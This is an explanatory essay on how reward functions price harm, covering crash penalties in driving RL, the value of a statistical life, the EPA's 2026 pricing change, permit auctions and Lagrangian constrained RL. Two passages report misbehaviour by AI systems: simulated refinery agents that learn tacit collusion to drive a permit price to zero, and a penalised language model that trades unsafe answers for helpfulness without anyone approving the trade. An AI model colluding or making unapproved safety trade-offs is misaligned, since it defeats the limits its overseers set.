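Published driving rewards have rarely come from a valuation study. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving in 2021 and examined ten of them closely. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had used trial and error. They trained a system, watched it drive, adjusted the weights and tried again until the driving looked acceptable. This can produce decent driving in the simulator, but the final weights may depend more on the algorithm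 and length of training used than on anyone's view of what a crash is worth.

Knox and colleagues then tested the reward functions without training anything. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions had enough information available to score both, and seven of those nine scored the crashing car higher, because the reward for half a journey's progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

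For a finer test, they calculated each function's indifference point, which is the crash rate at which it scores driving and staying parked equally. Let G be the total reward for a drive. A policy that arrives with probability p, and otherwise crashes halfway, scores pG(arrive) + (1 − p)G(crash) on average. Setting this equal to G(parked) and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(parked))

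The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. A successful trip covers the whole route, of length L, and a crashed one covers half of it, so the distance driven per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × L

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. Arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. Driving breaks even with staying parked at 9.5 successful trips per crash, so the indifference point is (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 km. A car that averages more than 100 km between crashes scores better than a parked one. With a reward function this simple, the indifference point is always the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre, whatever the length of the trip. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes therefore has to make the penalty at least 500,000 times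 the points for a kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with an estimated crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. They made the estimate by multiplying that age group's crash rate, the highest among American drivers, by 37. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions had its indifference point at a crash rate 2,000 times that estimate. Eight of the nine were for ordinary driving. The other came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to real-world standards.

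Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training a car crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either approach would let the final reward reflect real risks. The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, and there doesn't seem to be a later audit of the same kind, so the results may not describe the rewards that companies use now.

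### A driving reward in currency

Knox and colleagues propose expressing the whole driving reward in money, as the change in expected net profit across everyone a drive affects, including pedestrians and other drivers. The designer would not have to invent weights, because every item would already be in the same unit. They were surprised at how many of the conversions to money already existed, and their main example is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

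Other items are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and only the fine is already in dollars. Progress is also hard to price. A car that always stops halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second. A designer also has to avoid penalising the same damage twice, for instance by penalising both collisions in general and repair bills.

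A currency reward would pass the crash-or-park test easily, but it doesn't guarantee that a vehicle drives as safely as a person. Suppose each kilometre is worth $1 to the company and its customers after costs, and count only deaths. The formula above then puts the indifference point at one death per 14.2 million kilometres, about seven times the death rate assumed earlier. The rate is this high partly because the formula compares driving with parking, when a human driver might have made the delivery anyway. But even compared with a human driver, saving 50 cents per kilometre in wages would offset the penalty for about 3.5 extra deaths per 100 million kilometres. A price of $14.2 million per death therefore doesn't set the limit on deaths wanted by people who expect automated vehicles to be at least as safe as human drivers.

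### When an agency stops pricing harm

A designer who borrows official prices also depends on agencies to keep producing them. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most damaging air pollutants. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) found the change in the preamble to a routine rule on gas turbines.

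The agency gives its reasons in the economic analysis for that rule (EPA, 2026). It says its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". Many of them used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution avoided, although the real benefit depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. The agency also considers the health effects less certain where the air is already fairly clean. It plans to keep counting emissions in tons until it trusts its models enough to put a price on those emissions.

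The turbine analysis, for example, puts no price on nitrogen oxide emissions. It estimates that the rule will save turbine operators between $34 million and $87 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. Its yearly emissions estimates, added together, show that nitrogen oxides could fall by as much as 765 tons or rise by as much as 220 over the same period. To judge whether the savings would be worth any extra pollution, a reader has to find a price per ton elsewhere.

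An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetising health effects isn't the same as not considering or valuing them, but critics say that in practice it is. Mother Jones' opinion piece *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026) reports that by August the agency had extended the practice to nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and greenhouse gases, and that it no longer estimates how many lives a rule saves but still counts the full cost to industry. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that valuing expected lives saved at zero was unprecedented.

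Resources for the Future answers the EPA's argument about precision by noting that the agency had published confidence ranges with its health estimates for decades, and that the costs of a regulation are uncertain too. The turbine analysis includes six lines on uncertainty about costs but still reports them in dollars. The amounts can be large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the cost of the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

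The EPA is right that a national average can be badly wrong for a particular place, including one where a designer is training a delivery fleet. That is a reason to use local estimates or a range of prices rather than no price at all. In a reward function, an unpriced harm has a price of zero, which is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough estimate. A range may be all the designer needs. In the earlier example of three driving styles, every price between 1/3 of a euro and 3 euros per point of harm led to the same driving. Other agencies haven't necessarily followed the EPA, and the Department of Transportation still puts a dollar value on deaths on its current page.

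### Letting agents bid

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to price harm without an official estimate. They begin with two remedies for pollution. A government can tax each unit of pollution, but it has to know the right price. Or it can issue a fixed number of permits and let polluters trade them, which sets the price. They apply the same idea, a price set by trading, to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

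In their scheme, several agents share an environment. Before each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of actions. A central mechanism picks the combination with the highest total value, a\*, and charges agent i

pᵢ = maxᵦ Σⱼ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ vⱼ(a\*)

where both sums run over all the other agents, and vⱼ(b) is the value that agent j reports for combination b. The left-hand sum is the best the others could have done if agent i's wishes didn't count, and the right-hand sum is what they actually get. The difference is the harm that agent i does to the others, by their own valuation. Agent i then receives its reward minus this payment, so the payment does the job of λc. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

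Suppose a shortcut through a quiet street is worth $8 to a delivery van, and keeping the van out is worth $5 to an agent that bids for the residents. The van takes the shortcut and pays $5. The residents' agent can't gain by exaggerating. If it claimed $12, it would keep the van out but have to pay the $8 that the van lost, for something worth only $5 to the residents.

The residents may still find this unfair. The van's $5 goes to the mechanism, so they get the traffic and no compensation. If a quiet street really is worth $12 to them, they have to pay $8 to keep it. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem in an example where a seller has to pay to keep something it already owns. They give two ways to fix this, but both require the mechanism to subsidise the trade. Who should pay depends on who has a right to the quiet street, and the bids don't determine who has that right.

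Honest bidding is also harder to ensure than the example suggests. Ng and colleagues prove that bidding honestly is an agent's best strategy if the other agents do the same and everyone knows how the environment works. They point out that honest bidding is harder to achieve when agents are still learning what they value.

They also tested permits on two simulated oil refineries, one of which pollutes twice as much as the other for the same output. Each makes 20 cents of profit per litre, before any charge for greenhouse gases. When emissions are capped, the refineries bid each day for 15,000 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions.

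| Arrangement | Tons per day | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 302,664 | $0 |
| Fixed charge | just over 28,000 | $190 |
| Cap, each refinery bids all that the permits are worth to it | at most 15,000 | about $750 |
| Cap, each refinery learns to maximise its own profit | at most 15,000 | about $100 |
| Cap, both refineries learn to maximise their joint profit | at most 15,000 | $0 |

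In the last two rows, the refineries learned how to bid by reinforcement learning. When their reward was joint profit, they learned to keep the permit price at zero without communicating, just by observing how many permits each held. The cap, which someone still has to choose, limited pollution to the same amount in all three cases, while the price fell from $750 to zero. A permit price therefore isn't a reliable measure of damage, because it depends on how the polluters bid, and the people who breathe the air don't take part in the auction.

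Ng and colleagues argue that bidding could also restrain a very powerful system. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. As it uses up more of the world, other agents would increasingly value stopping it, until their combined bids exceeded its own. They accept that this works only if the agents are fairly evenly matched. If one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's combined, the mechanism will always choose what that agent wants.

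### Rich and poor neighbourhoods

All of these prices depend on what people are willing to pay, and people with more money can pay more. If a delivery company used a VSL of $14.2 million in a rich neighbourhood and $7.1 million in a poor one, its vehicles would accept twice the risk when overtaking a cyclist in the poor neighbourhood. Auction bids have the same bias, because an agent bidding for poor residents would usually have less to spend.

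For the delivery company, a single VSL for everyone, such as the Department of Transportation's, is easier to defend than lower values for poorer people. Its customers get faster deliveries, while the risk falls on people in the street who may never order anything. Economists can reasonably defend lower values in some other cases. If a poor village pays for its own crash barriers, using a VSL from a rich city could lead it to spend money on barriers that the villagers would rather spend on food or medicine.

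### Small risks and large ones

The most someone would pay to avoid a harm can differ from the least they would accept to put up with it. The theory behind the VSL predicts hardly any difference for small risks, but the difference can be enormous for large ones.

Take a person with $3.6 million in lifetime wealth and a VSL of $14.2 million. Assume that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and that no amount of money could make them more than about 11% better off than they are now. (In the formula, u(w) = 1 − e^(−w/s), with s about $1.58 million.) Their answers would be:

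| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 | $142 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $136,000 | $150,000 |
| 5% | $710,000 | $590,000 | $1.0 million |
| 9% | $1.3 million | $940,000 | $3.5 million |
| 10% | $1.4 million | $1.0 million | no amount |

The pattern holds under different assumptions, though the exact numbers change. People can't pay more than everything they own to avoid a risk, but there may be no amount they would accept to take it. The VSL works well for the risk in the first row, and ordinary driving imposes far smaller risks. At 10%, a designer who multiplied the risk by $14.2 million would treat $1.4 million as adequate compensation for a risk this person wouldn't accept at any price.

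In experiments, people often ask for much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, even when the object is a mug so cheap that wealth hardly matters. So the price of even a small harm can depend on whether people are asked what they would pay to avoid it or what they would accept to bear it. The second question seems fairer for a pedestrian who hasn't agreed to any risk from a delivery vehicle. Wage studies come closer to answering it than surveys about payment do, because they measure what workers accept in return for danger. But unlike the pedestrian, those workers chose jobs that carried the risk.

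Applying the VSL to catastrophes takes it much further from the evidence behind it. Multiplying $14.2 million by eight billion people gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. No wage data or survey answers support a figure that large. The same arithmetic gives an action with a 1-in-8-billion chance of killing everyone the same penalty as one that is certain to kill a single person. Many people would consider the first action worse because it also puts all future generations at risk. For some harms, the average may not be finite. The VSL is a reasonable price for the risks of a delivery van, but a designer of a system that could cause a catastrophe needs another way to control that risk.

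### Goods that may not compare

Anyone who uses these prices also assumes that people can compare the things being priced. Some philosophers think that certain goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. One argument for this uses small improvements. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to run a road to a new clinic through an old burial ground. After long thought, the members don't find either option better. If the two were equal, adding $100 to the clinic's budget would make the road the better option. But the members still don't find the road better with the extra $100. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal. Numbers can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

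One reply is that one option may be much better than the other, and the council members haven't yet worked out which. That is plausible for some hard choices, but less convincing when people know all the relevant facts and still can't rank the options.

Another reply is that a trained system has to act anyway. A vehicle that reaches the burial ground will either cross it or drive around it, and its choices over many trips imply a price even if nobody wrote one down. That is a good reason to make prices explicit, but an implied price only describes what the vehicle does. Crossing the burial ground to save two minutes doesn't show that the two minutes are worth more than the graves.

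Surveys can hide this kind of disagreement. Some respondents refuse to name a price for a forest or a sacred place because they reject the question. Analysts often call these protest answers and leave them out, so the average covers only people who were willing to name a price. If a designer uses such an average for the burial ground, the people who care most about the place may have had no influence on it. Closing the burial ground to vehicles would respect their refusal, but every delivery beyond it would take longer.

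## Fixed penalties: how large they must be and what they miss

Instead of fencing off the burial ground, a designer could penalise the van for entering it. The penalty must exceed the value of the shortcut. If time is worth $20 an hour, saving two minutes is worth about 67 cents, so a penalty of 50 cents would not stop the van from crossing the graves on every trip. A penalty of $1 would keep it out, but only until roadworks lengthen the detour so much that the shortcut saves more than three minutes.

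A far larger penalty would be large enough for the roadworks too, but it can also stop the deliveries. Early in training the van steers badly. Suppose it has a 1% chance of straying onto the burial ground each time it drives past. A $1,000 penalty then costs an average of $10 per trip, more than a $9 fee, so the van scores best by staying in the depot. Something similar may have happened on the Ant-Circle task, where policies trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

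### A large enough penalty exists

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a system that must stay out of a set of failure states, such as a crashed van. Failure incurs a one-time penalty λ and ends the run. From some other states, failure is already unavoidable, as when a van is sliding towards a wall too fast to stop. Massiani and colleagues prove that if λ exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where that is still possible. Such a policy also earns as much reward as any policy that never fails.

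Raising λ further leaves the optimal policy optimal, because that policy never fails and so its score does not depend on λ.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler version with a short proof. Suppose each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and a system that has made a fatal mistake fails within H steps. After the mistake it can collect at most r_max per step for H steps. Without the mistake, it could have stayed safe for ever and collected at least r_min at every step. In their setup, a failed system receives −C at every later step. The mistake is never worth making if

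C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A single deduction of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure has the same effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, that single deduction has to exceed these amounts:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Within 50 steps | Within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 11 | 65 | 173 |
| γ = 0.9 | 19 | 1,930 | 376,000 |

The differences come from discounting, which multiplies a penalty H steps away by γ^H. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 38,000. These amounts are sufficient, but a smaller penalty may be enough for a particular task.

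The formula does not depend on how bad the failure is. A scraped bumper and a pedestrian's death need the same penalty if the rewards, the discounting and the time to failure are the same. This penalty enforces a ban, so it need not match the value of a statistical life or any other price of harm.

### What raises the threshold

Massiani and colleagues work out the exact threshold for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it can rest for nothing. Driving the length of the shelf takes five seconds. If the robot drives off the near end, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. The reward is a bad one on purpose, and the penalty has to make up for it. If discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ seconds, and the fall lasts T seconds, the threshold is

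λ\* = τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(T/τ) − τ

With a horizon of τ = 1, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall, 39 for a three-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. For a one-second fall, lengthening the horizon from τ = 0.2 to τ = 1.5 lowers the threshold from 59 to about 4.2. Lengthening it further to τ = 10 raises the threshold to 5.4, because the points that the robot loses on its way to the far end count for more.

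If the designer penalised the robot at the ledge and ended the run there, the threshold would be only about 1. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first failure whenever one leads to another. For a van, that could mean penalising a loss of grip instead of the crash that follows it.

The required penalty depends just as much on the task reward. In another of their examples, a simplified satellite has to hold a certain altitude, and it fails if it hits the planet or drifts out of radio range. If the reward is 1 for resting at the target altitude and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite instead earns 1 whenever it is near the target altitude, at any speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover still collects rewards as it passes through. With a reward that deducts points for speed and thrust, the required penalty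 is 136. Failure ends the deductions, so a satellite in trouble can lose fewer points by failing than by saving itself.

Both rewards look reasonable, and engineers often write similar ones to give a system more guidance during training. Both need a penalty more than a hundred times the step reward, and a designer who tried penalties of 1, 10 and 50 would not have found one large enough.

### Where the guarantee stops

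The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that a system that can no longer avoid failure will fail within some fixed time, so it doesn't cover harms that can take arbitrarily long to appear. It also assumes a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

On streets, however, every trip may carry some chance of a collision. The only policy that never fails is then to stay parked, and a large enough penalty makes parking optimal. With a fee of €9 per trip and one collision per 100,000 trips, parking becomes optimal when the penalty reaches €900,000. Raising the penalty further never makes the result worse than the best policy that never fails, but here that policy delivers nothing. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under random disturbances that a system can always counter. Where some risk is unavoidable, they suggest a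 limit on risk instead.

A penalty can't reliably produce a small amount of risk, though. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that can either do nothing or take 1 point and then fail a step later. With γ = 0.1, a penalty of 10 cancels the point. Below 10 the best policy always fails, above 10 it never does, and at 10 every mixture of the two choices scores the same. If the designer wants the system to take the point one time in ten, no penalty singles out that policy. The delivery van has the same problem with a harm budget of 2, where the best policy mixes medium and fast driving. Only a penalty of 1/3 allows such a mixture, and training could then return any mix of the two, with harm anywhere from 1 to 4.

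The proof also assumes that training finds the true optimum. It does not hold for neural networks, in which the estimates for safe and doomed states affect one another, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough there. Most systems now trained this way use neural networks, so the theorem is more useful for choosing a penalty than for guaranteeing that the penalty is large enough.

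Very large penalties also cause trouble with neural networks. They discourage exploration early in training and produce numbers that are hard to fit. If a crash is worth −376,000 and a good step is worth 1, a 1% error in the estimate for the crash is larger than the total reward from thousands of good steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to look for the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though in theory any larger one is just as good.

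### Looking for the smallest penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to calculate that smallest penalty, allowing for chance. In one of their examples, a short chain of states, an unsafe state is one step from the start, the goal is two steps from the start, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If the penalty for the unsafe state is less than 2 points, the agent loses fewer points by ending the episode there than by going to the goal. If the last step to the goal sometimes fails and has to be repeated, the safe route takes more steps on average, so the penalty must be larger.

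Their formula for the reward in an unsafe state is

(r_min − r_max) × D/C

or r_min, if that is lower. D is the longest that a run can be expected to last before it ends, under any policy that does eventually end it. C measures how much the system's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 1 in a predictable world down to 0 when chance decides everything. Long runs and unpredictable surroundings both call for larger penalties.

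The formula is better treated as a cautious estimate, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present its result as exact. They say that any value below it makes the optimal policy as safe as possible and any value above it makes the policy unsafe. Suppose a van at a junction can turn left to the customer, for a reward of 1, or right into a ditch, and every other reward is 0. The formula gives −1 for the ditch, but the van turns left even without a penalty.

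Calculating D and C requires knowing how every policy would turn out, so in practice the penalty is estimated during training. The system records the lowest and highest estimates of future reward it has made so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, in a version of the task where any collision ended the run. Two algorithms that work with a harm budget, here set to zero, still learned short, risky runs that often ended in collisions. The robot trained with the estimated penalty collided far less often but also earned less reward.

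The method covers only failures that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms. Scaling would bring back the problem of deciding how bad each harm is.

Thomas and colleagues also update their penalty during training. After each run, their algorithm recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far, with H set to 10 steps. It also learns a model of how the world responds to actions, so it can learn about some failures by predicting them instead of causing them. On four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm earned about as much reward as several methods without such a model, with far fewer falls and other violations. The proof uses the worst outcome possible under the model, but the working version averages over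 predictions, which Thomas and colleagues found worked better, probably because always assuming the worst discouraged exploration.

### Trade-offs that no price selects

All of this work is about harm that should never happen. When some harm is acceptable, a fixed penalty can miss the best policy, however carefully the designer sets it.

Suppose training can produce a fourth driving style, careful, which earns €7 per trip and does 0.6 points of harm.

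| Style | Expected earnings | Expected harm | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Careful | 7 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 | −10 |

Careful driving scores higher than slow driving only if λ is below about 1.67, and higher than medium driving only if λ is above 5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so careful driving never scores highest. Yet with a budget of 0.6, it is the best single style, because medium and fast driving exceed the budget and slow driving earns €1 less.

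The gap disappears if the company can mix styles. Driving slowly on 40% of trips and at medium speed on 60% also averages 0.6 points of harm, and it earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = €7.80. A company that cares only about averages would not need careful driving. But the mixed policy does 1 point of harm on six trips out of ten, and a regulator who certifies a single driving style may not accept a random choice between two. In that case careful driving is the right choice, but no fixed penalty makes it the highest-scoring style.

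Ramirez and colleagues make the same point with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The problem is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes the loss, cos x (like lost earnings), while keeping the harm, sin x, no higher than a limit, say 0.6. As x rises, the loss falls and the harm grows, so the best choice is the largest x allowed, about 0.64, where the loss is 0.8.

With a fixed penalty c, the problem becomes to minimise

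cos x + c sin x

This curve is shaped like a dome, so its lowest point is always at one end. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, with a harm of 1, far over the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, with no harm but the highest possible loss. Even setting c to the shadow price at the limit, 0.75, gives π/2. As with the van, a mixture would do better than the best single answer. Choosing π/2 60% of the time and 0 otherwise has the same average harm and half the loss.

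The reason is visible on a chart that plots each driving style's harm along the bottom and its earnings up the side. A string stretched over the top of the points touches slow, medium and fast driving, while careful driving sits €0.80 below it. Under a fixed penalty, only the styles that the string touches can score highest. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer can't easily check for such dips in advance, because plotting the chart near the budget requires solving the problem with the budget first.

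### Penalising only the excess

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from this argument, because these penalise only the amount by which harm exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.6, the slow and careful styles of driving would incur no penalty, the medium style would incur 0.4λ and the fast style 3.4λ. Any λ above 5 makes careful driving score highest of the four. The designer still has to state a budget, but no longer needs a precise λ, because any value above the threshold will do.

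A penalty that switches on suddenly at the budget can make training unstable, since the system gets no warning until it has gone over. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey propose an algorithm called IP3O that makes the change gradual. Let x be the expected harm minus the budget. IP3O subtracts η times the following amount from the objective:

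x, if x is zero or more; α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

This is an ordinary penalty on any excess over the budget. When the system stays under budget, the penalty becomes negative and acts as a bonus, which soon levels off. With α = 0.5, a policy 1 unit under budget gets a bonus of 0.43η, and one 10 units under gets 0.5η. A bonus that kept growing could teach the system to avoid harm by giving up on the task.

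Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other harm-limiting methods on three collections of simulated robot tasks. The budget was usually 25 violations per run. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two collections and came close to the best in the third. Some of the other methods earned higher rewards on particular tasks, but did so by exceeding the budget. In a multi-vehicle driving test, IP3O's rewards were comparable to those of two existing methods.

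They also state that IP3O has the same solution as the original problem with a budget, as long as η is at least the shadow price of the budget. The bonus makes this doubtful. For a policy at the budget, reducing harm slightly gains η per unit and loses the shadow price per unit. If η is larger, the best policy therefore causes less harm than the budget allows. The difference is small if earnings rise smoothly with harm. With α = 0.5 and η ten times the shadow price, it is about 1.2 units out of 25.

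IP3O also still needs tuning. Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.5, 0.1 and 1 in the three collections. On two tasks where they varied it, 0.5 kept harm within the budget, while 0.1 earned more reward but often exceeded it. The choice of α therefore partly determines the trade-off between reward and harm, which the budget was supposed to settle.

### What tuning costs

Even when some fixed penalty would produce the right result, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections, with connection use standing in for harm. They started with a very low and a very high penalty, then repeatedly tried a value in between until the share of connections in use was within one percentage point of 50%.

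| Run | Penalty | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took nearly an hour, at about eight minutes per run. Ramirez and colleagues say that adjusting the penalty during training can reach the target in one run, and they measured the extra time for such a run at under 2%.

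The experiment shows how slow the search is, but not that missing the target matters. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the second run met the requirement with almost no loss of accuracy. The final run used 50.5% of the connections, slightly over the limit. Run 6 would have been the better choice for a requirement that is meant to be non-negotiable.

Overshooting did matter in their other experiment. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties, from zero to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%. The next one, 2.15, raised it to 75% but cut accuracy to 74%, and all the larger ones cut accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for an algorithm that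 adjusts the penalty automatically. For 15 of them, the average probability came out at 70% and accuracy was 84%.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a fixed penalty that works. It probably would have, since the adjustable penalty settled at 1.83. The comparison is still useful for a designer who doesn't know which values to try. Many step sizes bring an adjustable penalty to the right level, though at different speeds, while a fixed penalty has to be close to that level from the start.

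Finding the right penalties is harder when there are several harms, because changing one penalty can shift the right value for the others. Testing every combination of seven values for each of three penalties would take 343 training runs.

### A relaxed limit that looks like tuning

Ramirez and colleagues see a more fundamental problem: a fixed penalty doesn't state a limit that anyone can check. Suppose a company requires its language model to give no unsafe answers, and trains it with a penalty for giving them. The trained model may still give a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having had to propose or approve that trade.

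Lowering a penalty also loosens the requirement in a way that is easy to miss. If the delivery company cuts its penalty from 0.4 to 0.3, its vans switch from medium to fast driving and harm rises from 1 point per trip to 4. In the company's records, the cut looks like routine tuning. With a budget for harm, someone would have to raise the limit from 1 to 4, and a regulator or a resident could ask why.

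This is a good argument against penalties that designers pick by hand, but it is weaker against prices from valuation studies. A company that publicly uses $14.2 million per death can't quietly change it to $10 million, because anyone can compare the figure with the government's. And a company could still quietly loosen a budget, for example by keeping its limit at 1 but no longer counting scrapes as harm.

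### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty is often more natural than a limit for something that people would merely like less of, especially if there is no obvious threshold. Fuel use and wear on the van would be examples. They also accept that a fixed penalty is easy to add to existing training code and often gives decent results. In convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dips, the right fixed penalty gives the same answer as a limit would, though the designer still has to find that penalty.

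Limits have their own difficulties. Training with an adjustable penalty weight can oscillate or fail to settle, and the usual remedies add more settings to tune. On the cosine problem, the basic version of the method either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the weight to make it work. A system that stays within its limit on the training data may also exceed it in use, though they argue that a fixed penalty offers no better protection against this.

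Their case therefore depends on deciding beforehand what counts as a requirement, and people disagree about whether limiting road deaths is one. Some put a dollar value on the risk and trade it off against faster deliveries, while others require vehicles to be at least as safe as human drivers.

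## Prices that training finds for itself

Suppose the delivery company has decided that its vans may do at most 2 points of harm per trip on average. The usual way to meet such a budget is to let the training algorithm set the price, raising it while the van exceeds the budget and lowering it while there is room to spare. (Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, does the same with harm scores learned from human judgement.)

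### From a budget to a price

The standard tool for this is the Lagrangian, a function that replaces a limit with a charge. For a CMDP with one budget it is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(Jc(π) − d)

The formula subtracts λ for every unit of harm over the budget and adds λ for every unit under it. Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Because λd is the same for every policy, a policy that maximises L also maximises the penalised return, J(π) − λJc(π). Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for such a policy.

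We still need to choose the price λ. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at that price. A policy within the budget never scores less on L than its actual return, because L includes a credit for any unused budget. So g(λ) is a ceiling on what the company can earn within the budget. The most informative price is the one with the lowest ceiling, and mathematicians call the search for it the dual problem.

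For the van with d = 2, the values of L are:

| Style | L | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 + 2λ | 6 | 6.4 | 6.67 | 8 | 12 |
| Medium | 9 + λ | 9 | 9.2 | 9.33 | 10 | 12 |
| Fast | 10 − 2λ | 10 | 9.6 | 9.33 | 8 | 4 |
| Ceiling, g(λ) | | 10 | 9.6 | 9.33 | 10 | 12 |

The ceiling is lowest at a price of 1/3, where it equals €9.33. The best mix of medium and fast driving earns exactly that amount with this budget.

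### The training loop

Outside a worked example, the algorithm has to find the price while it trains the policy, by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes.
2. Average the harm in those episodes to estimate the policy's cost.
3. Update the policy to increase r − λc.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(cost − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the price moves, and the max(0, …) keeps the price from going negative, which would reward harm. Kushwaha and colleagues derive the fourth step from the dual problem. The slope of g(λ) at any price is d minus the cost of the best policy for that price, so the update moves λ towards the value that gives the lowest ceiling.

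Suppose the van starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1, and each round of training finds the best driving style for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Best style | Harm | Harm minus budget | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | +2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Fast | 4 | +2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Medium | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Fast | 4 | +2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Medium | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | Medium | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

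From round 4 on, the price cycles through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Over each cycle, the van averages 2 points of harm and €9.33 per trip, the same as the best mix. But no single round produces that mix. If the company stops training and keeps the latest policy, the van will either always drive fast, causing twice the harm the budget allows, or always drive at medium speed, earning 33 cents less per trip than the best mix.

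A smaller step size η makes the price λ more accurate but takes longer. With η = 0.01, λ cycles through 0.33, 0.35 and 0.34, but the van drives fast for the first 17 rounds instead of the first two. It takes longer because λ is a running total. Unless it hits zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times all the harm over budget so far. To raise λ from 0 to 1/3, the van first has to do 3⅓ points of excess harm with η = 0.1, or 33⅓ points with η = 0.01. This harm matters if the van is learning on real streets rather than in a simulator.

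Starting with a high price avoids the excess harm but sacrifices earnings. From λ = 5, with η = 0.1, the van would drive slowly for about ten rounds and at medium speed for about 25 more before it first drove fast. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the manual of a widely used software library, warns that the system may earn little if the starting price or the step size is too large, and may break its limits if they are too small.

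### What the final price measures

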